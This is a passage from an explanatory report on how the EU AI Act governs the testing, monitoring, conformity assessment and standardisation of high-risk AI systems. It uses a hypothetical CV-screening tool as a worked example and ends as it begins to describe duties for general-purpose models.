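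artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* page sets out the main conditions. The provider must write a plan covering the test's aims, methods, location, population, duration and monitoring, and submit it to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. The authority must approve the plan, but if it doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules out tacit approval. An overworked authority could thus let a test on job applicants go ahead without anyone having read the plan.

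The test may last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority first. The provider must also register the test in the EU database. Under the Council of the European Union's text of the Act, only the authorities and the Commission can see this entry unless the provider agrees to publish it.

These rules originally covered only Annex III systems. The EU's 2026 amendment extended them to most regulated products, including medical devices such as the surgical robot. Member states may now set up their own testing frameworks for the remaining products, such as aircraft and machinery.

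Article 61 requires the provider to obtain informed consent from the people on whom it tests the system. According to the copy of the article published by DATUREX, a data protection consultancy, they must be told beforehand that they may refuse, or withdraw at any time, without giving a reason and without disadvantage. They must also be told how to ask for the system's output to be reversed or disregarded. The European Commission's *Recital 141* page gives an exception for law enforcement where asking for consent would make the test impossible.

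Consent protects applicants, but it can distort the test result. Suppose the employer near the port has 1,000 qualified applicants. The tool would wrongly mark 28 of the 200 with foreign certificates and 24 of the other 800, or 5.2 per cent overall. Only half of those with foreign certificates consent, because they have good reason to distrust such software, compared with three-quarters of the others. If the tool's error rate in each group is the same among those who consent, it wrongly marks 14 of 100 and 18 of 600. The measured error rate is then 32 of 700, or 4.6 per cent, because the group with the higher error rate is underrepresented in the test. A provider can correct for this by weighting the groups, but only for characteristics it has recorded.

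Someone who needs a job may also not be entirely free to refuse to take part in a test. The Act forbids any disadvantage for refusing, but applicants can't check whether the employer complies.

Article 60 also requires that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's outputs. The safest way to meet this condition is to run the tool silently, so that recruiters judge every application without seeing the ranking. The provider later compares their decisions with the tool's. Nobody loses an interview because of the tool, and the provider gets a human judgement even on applicants the tool would have rejected.

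But a silent test can't show how recruiters behave when they see the ranking. To learn that, the provider has to show it to them, and somebody else has to reread the rejected applications before the employer fills the job. This would show how recruiters behave when mistakes are as rare as in actual use, which is hard to test in a laboratory. Such a test needs roughly 12,100 marked applications. Recruiters would review these as part of their normal work, but somebody would still have to reread them all. Few employers receive that many applications in six months, so the provider would probably need several employers.

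### Regulatory sandboxes

A provider can apply to join a regulatory sandbox, in which an authority supervises the development and testing of a system for a limited time before release. The provider and the authority agree on a plan, which can include testing in real-world conditions. At the end, the authority writes an exit report that the provider can use as evidence of compliance. Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take the report positively into account.

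Under the amended Article 57, every member state must have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than the Act first required. Member states may share one. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models and some systems built on them, may set up another at EU level.

Spain started its AI sandbox before the deadline. *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026), from Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service, reports that the programme received 44 applications and that 11 systems completed it by June 2026. Participants first received training and advice on their obligations, then analysed and adapted their systems, and finally had their compliance verified.

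The ministry's announcement gives no error rates, pass marks or examples of systems that failed a requirement, so it isn't evidence that the required tests work. The guidance may be more useful, because eleven systems are very few compared with the number of companies that will have to comply, and most providers will learn from a sandbox only through what it publishes. AESIA (2025) lists two introductory guides, thirteen technical ones and a checklist tool, and plans to revise them as standards and EU guidance develop. The "forced error" mode for testing overseers comes from this set.

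In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur's *AI regulatory sandboxes* page lists a simulated sandbox and the regulator's participation in EUSAiR, a European pilot project. A simulation can test an authority's procedures, but it provides little evidence of how a real system affects real people.

### What the employer must do

After the sale, the provider no longer controls how people use the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out what deployers must do. They must:

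- use the system according to its instructions
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system and, where relevant, inform the provider
- keep the logs they control for at least six months.

If an employer has reason to think the CV-screening tool may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when recruiters follow the instructions, it must inform the provider and the authority and stop using the tool. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them at work, for example to rank staff who apply for an internal post.

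Deployers have to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so the extent of this duty depends on what the instructions say. If they tell an employer to compare recommendation rates for women and men every month, an employer that never does so is in breach. If they only advise it to "monitor performance regularly", almost any activity will satisfy the duty. The provider should therefore write the instructions with its own monitoring plan in mind, because they are its best chance to get useful data.

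The duty concerning input data also affects whether the provider's test results still apply. If an employer replaces its application form with one that has no field for certificates, the tool no longer receives information it had when the provider tested it. The employer is responsible for the form, but its staff may not realise that the change matters unless the instructions list the fields the tool needs.

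### Fundamental rights impact assessments

Some deployers must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. Article 27 imposes this duty on public bodies and private companies that provide public services, for nearly all the uses in Annex III. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. A city that uses the CV-screening tool therefore has to do an assessment, but a private warehouse company that uses the same tool does not.

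The assessment must describe how the deployer will use the system, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected, and which harms they face. It must also describe the human oversight and what the deployer will do if a harm occurs, including how people can complain. The deployer then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results.

To estimate the harms, the city needs information that only the provider has: error rates for relevant groups, known causes of mistakes, and the workload at which recruiters were able to catch them. The instructions may leave out the results for specific groups, so the city should ask for them before it signs a contract. It also needs to know what share of its own applicants belongs to each group. If 20 per cent of its qualified applicants have foreign certificates, the city will underestimate the harm by about a third if it uses the provider's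 overall error rate of 3.5 per cent.

The Act lets deployers rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider, in similar cases. This saves work but makes copying tempting. Under the 2026 amendment, deployers may also reuse relevant parts of the impact assessment that data protection law requires. The amendment also requires the AI Office to develop a questionnaire for deployers. A good questionnaire would ask deployers for their own figures, because they could answer purely descriptive questions without having seen any test results.

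### The monitoring plan

After release, the main duty returns to the provider. Article 72 requires a post-market monitoring system that "actively and systematically" collects and analyses data on the AI system's performance. The data must let the provider evaluate whether the AI system still meets the requirements for high-risk systems, including those on human oversight. Only waiting for complaints isn't active monitoring, and most people whom the CV-screening tool wrongly rejects would never know they had reason to complain.

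Monitoring after release must be proportionate to the technology and its risks, and must cover interaction with other AI systems where relevant. For example, applicants may start using chatbots to write their CVs. If a CV-scoring tool was trained on CVs that people wrote themselves, its scores may come to depend on which chatbot an applicant used.

The provider must write a monitoring plan and include it in the technical documentation. The 2026 amendment kept this duty but removed the Commission's obligation to adopt a binding template and a list of required elements by early 2026. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the requirements start to apply to Annex III systems. According to the amendment's recitals, this change gives providers the flexibility to design a plan that suits their organisation. But two providers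 of hiring tools may then monitor entirely different things, which will make their results hard to compare.

### A monitoring example

The CV-screening tool's provider can't observe wrongful rejections directly, since nobody records which of the rejected applicants were qualified. It has to watch for signals that are easier to measure and decide in advance which test to repeat when one of them changes:

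| Signal | Possible causes | Test to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| More applicants have foreign certificates. | The applicants no longer resemble the test sample. | Wrongful rejections, with extra people from the growing group |
| The tool recommends 12 per cent of women instead of 15, while the figure for men stays at 15. | The tool treats women worse, or different women are applying. | Wrongful rejections by sex, and copied CVs that differ in one detail |
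| The tool can't read more of the files. | A popular website has introduced a new CV layout. | Robustness to changes of layout |
| Recruiters override the tool less often. | The tool makes fewer mistakes, or recruiters pay less attention. | Wrongful rejections on new applications, and the recruiter trial with planted mistakes |

Providers can use these signals to decide where to look for problems, but none of them proves that the tool has become worse. Recommendation rates, for instance, can change because an employer advertised a different job. The provider therefore repeats the test to get evidence for the risk management process.

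The provider can derive some alarm levels from earlier results. With error rates of 14 per cent for people with foreign certificates and 2.95 per cent for others, the overall rate reaches the limit of 5 per cent when their share *s* of qualified applicants satisfies this equation:

14*s* + 2.95(1 − *s*) = 5, so *s* = 2.05 / 11.05 = 0.19

An alarm at 19 per cent would come too late, because the provider needs time to test and both error rates are uncertain. An alarm at 10 per cent, where the expected overall rate is about 4.1 per cent, would leave some room.

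Alarms can also be too sensitive. If 200 employers use the tool and the provider checks four signals for each of them every month, it makes 9,600 checks a year. If each check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, there will be about 480 a year. Staff who have to investigate more than one a day will soon start to ignore them. The provider can require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, or combine the employers' data, although the combined figures may hide a problem at one employer.

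#### Why a falling override rate is ambiguous

The override rate is probably the easiest signal to collect and the easiest to misread. Suppose the tool marks 24,200 applicants "not recommended" in each quarter, and recruiters override it 40 times in the first quarter but only 30 times in the second. There are at least two possible explanations:

| | First quarter | Second quarter if the tool improved | Second quarter if recruiters became less attentive |
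|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants among those marked | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants whom recruiters rescue | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Unqualified applicants whom they invite | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| All overrides | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Qualified applicants who stay rejected | 80 | 40 | 90 |

Wrongful rejections have halved in one case and risen by an eighth in the other, but the override rate is the same in both. Checking how well the invited applicants did wouldn't reveal the difference either, because both cases have 10 justified overrides and 20 unjustified ones, and they differ only in the applicants nobody invited.

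The provider therefore has to review some of the 24,170 applicants who stay rejected. A random sample of 5,000 would contain about 8 qualified people if the tool had improved and about 19 if the recruiters had become careless. That difference is large enough to tell the two cases apart fairly reliably, but reading the sample would take about 167 hours. Repeating the recruiter trial with planted mistakes would be quicker and would test the recruiters' attention directly, though they may try harder when they know about the test.

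A rising override rate is also ambiguous. Recruiters may be catching more mistakes, or they may have stopped trusting a tool that works as well as before.

### Serious incidents

Serious incidents must be reported to the authorities. The Act's definition, which appears in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, covers incidents that directly or indirectly cause death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A hiring tool that unlawfully discriminates against women can therefore cause a serious incident without injuring anyone.

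Article 73 requires the provider to report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The latest date depends on the type of incident:

- 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident, in most cases
- 10 days if someone has died
- 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

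The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. For medical devices such as the surgical robot, the AI Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because device law has its own reporting system for injuries.

These deadlines work well when a robot injures a patient on a known day, but discrimination by a hiring tool usually shows up gradually in statistics. The recommendation rate for women might drop in March, a repeated test might confirm a problem in May, and a lawyer might conclude in June that it breaches equality law. It isn't obvious on which of these dates the provider became "aware". If the reporting period starts in March, providers will have to report many drops that are due to chance, but if it starts in June, they can postpone the deadline by investigating slowly.

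The Commission's draft guidance covers what counts as a serious incident, how to assess causality and when a provider becomes aware of an incident, and it includes a reporting template, according to *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page by Latvia's central bank. The Act set August 2025 as the deadline for the guidance, but the bank's page, updated after the 2026 amendment, still lists it as a draft.

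After reporting, the provider must investigate the incident, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, its investigation must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A software company's first instinct is to fix the fault and release an update, which could destroy the evidence. The provider of the CV-screening tool should keep a working copy of every released version and its settings, so that an evaluator can rerun the affected applications on the version that rejected them.

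### Updates that require a new assessment

Most AI products change often, and the provider must decide which changes invalidate its earlier evidence. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", even if only the current deployer will use the modified system. The Act defines this as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

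If the provider starts selling the CV-screening tool for hiring drivers, the intended purpose changes, which clearly requires a new assessment. Retraining the tool on new applications is harder to classify because its effect on compliance depends on how it changes error rates. Even if the change seems small, the provider has to test the new version to find out whether the law requires a new assessment.

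The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. According to Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, changes to such a system and its performance aren't substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. For the CV-screening tool, the provider might specify that the tool will learn from new applications every quarter, that wrongful rejections must stay below 5 per cent, and that the rates for women and men must not differ by more than 2 percentage points. The provider would still have to test each version against these limits, but a version within them wouldn't need a new conformity assessment.

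This rewards providers for planning their tests early, but each version could be slightly worse than the last and still stay within the limits. After two years, the tool might wrongly reject 4.9 per cent of qualified applicants instead of 3.5 per cent. Comparing each version with the one originally assessed, as well as with the limits, would at least make the decline visible.

A list published on IPEX, a platform for exchange between EU parliaments, shows that guidelines on substantial modification and post-market monitoring were in preparation. Until the guidelines appear, a provider has an incentive to call its updates minor. The incentive is stronger for systems that were on sale before the requirements apply, because a significant design change would end their exemption.

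### Deployers have the data, but providers have the duty

The monitoring example depends on the provider receiving the data it needs. Article 72 refers to data that "may be provided by deployers", and Article 26 requires deployers to inform providers only "where relevant". Neither article clearly obliges an employer to send its provider monthly figures.

The data a provider can see depends on where the software runs. If the provider hosts the CV-screening tool on its own servers, it may hold the logs, and must then keep them. If the employer runs the tool on its own computers, the provider may see no data unless the employer sends it. Even a hosted tool doesn't usually record what happens later, such as whether an applicant did well in the interview.

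Employers also have reasons not to share. Applications contain personal data, and figures that show a gap between women and men could help a rejected applicant win a discrimination case against the employer. But an employer that keeps its data to itself may be unable to detect a problem. With 50 qualified applicants a year, it would expect the tool to wrongly mark about two of them, which is far too few to reveal a pattern, and only the provider can combine results from many employers.

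The difficulty is greatest for ethnicity, health and other sensitive data. Under Article 4a, employers may use such data to look for bias but may not pass it to the provider. The provider could supply a program that runs on the employer's computers, compares the groups and returns only totals. Totals for large groups are probably not personal data, so returning them seems compatible with the ban. But if only two applicants at a small employer belong to a minority, the totals could reveal what happened to each of them.

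The provider can make such reports a condition of the contract. It would need to agree on the figures, intervals and definitions before the sale, because if 200 employers each define an "override" differently, nobody can combine their data. A large employer may refuse, and a provider that insists could lose the sale to a competitor that asks for less.

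## Who checks the evaluation, and against which standards

The provider produces most of the evidence about its own system and has a commercial interest in good results. The Act gives outsiders the right to check this evidence, but for most high-risk systems, including the CV-screening tool, no outsider has to do so before the system goes on sale.

### From test report to legal evidence

A test report goes into the technical documentation, and the conformity assessment determines whether that documentation shows that the system complies. The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity and so takes responsibility for the system's compliance. It must keep the declaration and the documentation available to the authorities for ten years, so it may have to justify in 2036 an error rate reported in 2027.

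The European Commission's *General FAQ* on standards explains that following a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity, which shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. If an authority doubts a provider's robustness test, the authority has to show that the system falls short if the provider followed a harmonised standard, whereas a provider that devised its own method has to show that the method was good enough. Each harmonised standard has an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements, and the presumption covers only those clauses.

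Article 42 adds a presumption that a system's data suit the setting where people will use it, as Article 10 requires, if the provider trained and tested the system on data that reflect that setting. A provider that trained and tested its hiring tool on applications from a port city would benefit when it sells the tool there. The presumption covers only the choice of data, so the tool could still have an unacceptable error rate.

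### Self-assessment or a notified body

Article 43 provides two main procedures for conformity assessment:

| | Internal control (Annex VI) | Notified body (Annex VII) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The provider | An independent body, which the provider usually chooses and pays |
| Test results | The provider examines its own documentation. | The body examines the documentation and can demand more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it runs its own. |
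| Access to data and model | No outsider needs access. | The body gets the data sets where necessary, and the trained model only if all other reasonable means have failed. |
| Later audits | None by a notified body | The body audits the provider periodically and may test the system again. |
| Outcome | The provider's declaration | A certificate, valid for up to four years for Annex III systems, and the provider's declaration |

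In every Annex III area except biometrics, providers assess their own systems, a procedure called internal control. The provider of a hiring tool, for example, does this with or without a standard. A provider of a biometric system, such as face recognition, may choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself. Because standards are lacking, a notified body must assess face recognition systems.

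The relevant product law sets the procedure for assessing AI in regulated products. A notified body that assesses a surgical robot as a medical device also assesses its AI, with the same powers to demand and run tests. Suppose surgeons stopped the robot too late in 24 of 200 simulated faults. The body might object that the surgeons knew a fault was coming, and ask for a test in which they don't expect one.

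The European Union's 2026 amendment to the AI Act lets notified bodies for medical devices and other products assess AI before they are separately designated under the Act, if an earlier review covered their independence and competence. They must apply for designation by 28 January 2028. Some product laws also let manufacturers avoid a notified body if they follow harmonised standards. For products with high-risk AI, this option now requires standards or common specifications that cover all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, so it would be unavailable if none covered human oversight.

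Internal control could encourage lenient tests, because the company that sells the CV-screening tool also sets the limit on wrongful rejections, chooses the test data and decides whether the tool has passed. Annex VI doesn't require a separate team within the company to review the results. A notified body would reduce this problem but not remove it, because a provider can usually choose which one to hire. The Commission may extend the notified body procedure to other Annex III uses.

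### What authorities can check later

Once a system is on the market, the market surveillance authority can examine it. Article 74 entitles the authority to the documentation and to the training, validation and test data, as far as it needs them for its task. It can demand the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has either exhausted the tests and audits based on the data and documentation or found them insufficient.

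Source code may be of limited use to an authority. The authority could learn from the CV-screening tool's code why it misreads a two-column layout. But if the tool marks down career breaks, the cause probably lies in the numerical values the model learned in training. The authority would detect that penalty more easily by testing copies of a CV that differ in only one detail.

If a system doesn't comply, the authority can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it. The presumption of conformity doesn't prevent the authority from also acting against a system that meets every requirement but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

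The Commission's AI Office supervises some systems in place of the national authority. It usually supervises a hiring tool, for example, if the company that makes the tool, or another company in its group, also developed the general-purpose model the tool is built on. The Office can inspect premises, question staff and order the company to provide access to the system. A national authority that suspects an infringement can ask the Office to assess the matter, and the Office must tell the authority within four months whether it intends to act.

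Article 77 lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as national equality bodies, request documents about an AI system. Since the amendment, they send these requests to the market surveillance authority, which must get the documents from the provider or deployer if necessary. If the documents don't show whether someone has breached fundamental rights law, the body can ask the authority to organise a test of the system.

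This power could help rejected applicants, who have no right to see the test reports. Suppose several women complain that the CV-screening tool penalises parental leave. The equality body reads the provider's reports, finds no test of career breaks since the last update, and asks for one. However, somebody first has to suspect discrimination, and a single rejection letter rarely gives an applicant reason to suspect it.

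### How much a recheck can reveal

An authority can easily compare the date of the test plan with the dates of the test reports, look in the logs for failed runs that the reports omit, and recalculate the error rates. But it can't tell from documents whether the applicants labelled "qualified" really were, or whether an employer's recruiters behave like those in the provider's trial.

A new test provides better evidence but costs more. The CV-screening tool's provider reports that the tool wrongly marks 3.5 per cent of qualified applicants "not recommended". Suppose an authority runs the tool on 200 new applications from qualified people and decides beforehand to challenge the report if it finds 13 or more errors:

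| True error rate | Expected errors in 200 cases | Chance of 13 or more errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5%, as reported | 7 | 2.5% |
| 6% | 12 | 42% |
| 10% | 20 | 97% |

The authority would almost certainly detect an error rate of 10 per cent, but it would probably miss a rate of 6 per cent, which still exceeds the provider's own limit of 5 per cent. If one applicant in ten is qualified, finding 200 qualified people would also require judging about 2,000 applications, which would take about 67 hours at two minutes each. An authority responsible for hundreds of products could do this for only a few.

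Trial assessments so far provide little evidence of how well such checks work. AIReg-Bench, the benchmark that tests language models as assistants to inspectors, consists of 120 excerpts from technical documentation for invented systems. Legal experts judged whether each system, as described, violated particular articles of the Act. Because the systems are invented, the benchmark can show whether a reader notices a problem on paper, but not whether documentation matches how a system behaves. Spain's sandbox checked real systems, but the published results don't show what the assessors managed to verify.

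### Fines and the chance of being caught

Under Article 99, a provider that breaches its duties for high-risk systems faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, and the 2026 amendment extended this rule to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger firms. The fine for giving an authority or notified body incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request is up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of turnover.

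Suppose the CV-screening tool's provider is a medium-sized company with an annual turnover of €40 million. Its maximum fine for inadequate testing is €1.2 million. If testing badly saves it €100,000, the expected fine exceeds the saving only if the chance of paying the maximum is above about 8 per cent. The chance could easily be lower, since few authorities will have time to repeat many tests. A recall or the loss of customers might worry the provider more.

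### The first standard: quality management

Article 17 requires providers to have a quality management system, a set of written policies and procedures for complying with the Act. This is meant to keep a provider from preparing one excellent test for the conformity assessment and testing carelessly afterwards. The system must include test procedures to carry out before, during and after development, and state how often to carry them out. It must also set out who is responsible for what.

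For the CV-screening tool, the procedures could specify that:

- a manager outside the sales department approves the limit on wrongful rejections before each test
- developers may not see the final test data
- nobody may repeat a failed test without recording the failure and changing the tool
- every retrained version goes through the full test again.

Rules like these would also help an inspector. If the provider's procedures forbid unrecorded tests, an unrecorded test is a clear breach, whereas without the rule the provider could call it an informal experiment.

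Article 17 lets providers adapt the quality management system to their size, as long as they keep the rigour needed for compliance. The amendment also lets small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked enterprises comply with certain elements in a simplified way, which previously only microenterprises could do.

The first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the reference appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, which gives the standard its legal effect.

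Many companies already use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but following it doesn't give them a presumption of conformity with the Act. The European Commission found that the standard differs fundamentally from the Act in its objective and in what it means by "risk". In ISO management standards, a risk is roughly an uncertainty that affects an organisation's objectives, which could include its reputation or profits, whereas the Act addresses harm to other people.

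EN 18286 helps providers meet Article 17, but following it doesn't show that a particular system is safe. A provider could have excellent procedures for approving, documenting and applying a limit of 10 per cent wrongful rejections, and that limit could still be too high. Accuracy, human oversight and most other requirements need their own standards.

### Why the other standards are late

The Commission has requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Its original request of May 2023 set a deadline of 30 April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed.

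In October 2025, the two organisations took exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the usual working groups for information and final comments. Anyone interested could then comment in a public enquiry. A standard that passes the enquiry can skip the formal vote.

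When a draft standard skips the vote, CEN and CENELEC deal with the comments from the enquiry only in the next version. Suppose a psychologist points out that a questionnaire could satisfy the clause on automation bias. If the draft skips the vote, even a convincing comment wouldn't change the version that providers use first.

The other standards were still unfinished in autumn 2026. The comment period for the draft on human oversight ended only on 7 October. The Commission also has to review each published standard before citing it in the Official Journal. EN 18286 took about 11 weeks from the announcement of its publication to its citation. If the remaining standards came out at the end of December and took equally long, the Commission would cite them by mid-March 2027, more than eight months before the requirements for Annex III systems apply. A six-month delay would leave providers about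 two and a half months, which is very little time to redesign a test and recruit people for it.

The Commission's review could cause delays. The Commission checks, among other things, that the tests in a standard are reproducible and appropriate, and that the text leaves no room for arbitrary choices. When it reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with the standards' structure and scope, how they fitted together, and how detailed their technical requirements were. It is hard for a standard to let providers choose metrics and thresholds and still leave no room for arbitrary choices. A standard could do this by prescribing how providers must choose and justify a threshold, without setting the figure.

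### What a provider does without a standard

A provider with no standard to follow must still meet the Act's requirements. Its quality management system has to state how it will ensure compliance, and its technical documentation must describe in detail the solutions it has adopted. It can use a draft European standard or an international one as a guide, but neither creates a presumption of conformity.

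The provider of the CV-screening tool would therefore have to explain its choices from first principles. For robustness, it would have to explain how it chose the changes it tested and justify the largest drop in performance it tolerates. An authority may disagree with any of these choices. The provider should at least record why it rejected the obvious alternatives, because its reasons will be difficult to reconstruct years later.

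Under Article 41, the Commission can instead adopt common specifications if, for example, the standards bodies miss their deadline or their standards don't sufficiently address fundamental rights, and if no reference to a suitable standard is expected in the Official Journal within a reasonable time. A system that follows common specifications gets the same presumption as one that follows a harmonised standard. But common specifications are harder to ignore than harmonised standards, because a provider that doesn't follow them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

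In February 2026, the Commission was not planning any common specifications. It said it could issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Guidance would tell a provider what the Commission expects but, unlike common specifications, wouldn't shift the burden of proof. To write common specifications, the Commission would have to settle technical questions that an expert committee has found difficult for years.

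### Private committees and public rights

The standards have drawn criticism for how they are drafted as well as for their delay. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It argued that large companies dominate the committee that drafts the standards, and that the public can't find out who the experts work for. Since the standards have legal effects and touch on fundamental rights, it wanted the Commission to ensure that experts' affiliations, consultants' clients, minutes and working documents become public.

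A standard's clause on automation bias, for example, could require experiments with overseers, which providers would have to pay for, or it could accept a warning on the screen. The warning would save providers money, but the harm would fall on the people the system wrongly rejects. An outsider reading the finished clause can't tell whether those who argued for the cheaper version worked for companies that benefit from it.

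The Commission pointed out in its reply to the Ombudsman that EU product law has relied on such standards since 1985. This is a good argument for the method in general, but a weaker one for questions about rights, which product standards have rarely had to settle.

The Commission also argued that the work requires technical expertise from industry. If the standards committee adopted the conflict-of-interest rules of the Commission's own expert groups, it would have to exclude people who work for AI providers. But the committee could publish its experts' affiliations without excluding anyone. The Commission's only reply on disclosure was that someone would first have to assess how this would affect the business model of CEN and CENELEC.

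Public bodies also have some expertise. About a dozen officials took part in the February 2025 review, and the Commission concluded it could assess the standards without outside consultants. But reviewing a finished text is easier than writing one. The Commission also says it may not interfere with the technical content as long as the standard meets its legal objectives.

Civil society takes part in the committee's work. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that about 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's meeting in November 2025, including representatives of consumers, trade unions, small businesses, equality bodies and children's rights organisations. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in all the working groups, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) notes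 that ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

Their influence is harder to judge. According to the Commission, a survey found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the committee's experts. It's unclear from that total how many represent civil society, and an "independent" could be a consultant with industry clients. Influence also depends on money, because following ten standards for several years takes a lot of staff time. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000, but those sums have to cover all their work on standards.

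#### Paying to read the rules

The standards bodies also sell the texts. DIN (2026) charges at least €149.80 for its edition of the draft on quality management. At that price, a full set of ten standards would cost about €1,500. This is a minor expense for most providers, but it could deter a rejected applicant or a small charity that wants to know whether a hiring tool was properly tested.

In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, as Euronews (2024) reported. The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law, but says a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal cites it. On this view, anyone can now ask the Commission for EN 18286, but the public has no right to the drafts, which are the only versions it could still influence. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho,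 noted in April 2026 that the court had not decided whether the public interest also extends to minutes and lists of participants.

#### The Ombudsman's decision

Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She concluded that the Commission holds the standards bodies accountable, meaningfully reviews the standards before approving them, and is working to increase civil society's participation.

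The European Ombudsman nevertheless stressed that measures with such an important role in EU law should be developed transparently. Two days later, her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced her non-binding suggestions that the Commission press the standards bodies for more openness. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations with their own confidentiality rules, and they could finish most of the remaining standards before those rules change.

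## How general-purpose AI models are evaluated under the Act

The tests described so far start from a system's intended purpose. A large language model has no single purpose. The same model can rank job applicants, write software or suggest recipes, so its provider can't list every use, let alone test them all. The Act's definition of general-purpose models, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* page, covers models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Act regulates these models according to their capabilities, rather than according to risk as it does AI systems. The European Parliament's research service notes that the Council and the Parliament added the chapter on them to the Commission's original proposal.

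Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 has required providers of general-purpose models to have technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Article 55 adds heavier duties for models with systemic risk. Their providers must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it behave harmfully
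- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

### Which models pose a systemic risk

The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or its effects on matters such as public health, security or fundamental rights. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on the model.

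Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. A common rule of thumb estimates this number for language models:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numerical values a model learns, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, just below the threshold of 10²⁵. With 20 trillion tokens, it takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ and exceeds the threshold. The two models might have similar capabilities, but a provider can calculate the number of operations before anyone has tested the model.

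A provider whose model meets the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can change the threshold, or designate further models based on their evaluated capabilities, number of users, scalability or access to tools. In *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules*, Mills (2026) presents 10,000 registered business users as a second threshold, but the number of users is only one criterion for designation.

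### A voluntary code instead of standards

By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models. Providers can instead use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). According to a guide by the law firm AKD, *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the transparency and copyright chapters apply to all model providers, while the Safety and Security chapter applies only to those with duties under Article 55. Independent experts led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter, which took nine months (statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their most advanced models.

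Following the Code doesn't create a presumption of conformity and, by the Code's own terms, isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. A provider that doesn't sign must show its compliance in another way. The first signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI explained how its practices fit the Code.

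### From a risk to a release decision

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how it will assess risks and decide whether they are acceptable. It then goes through four steps, at least before each new model's release:

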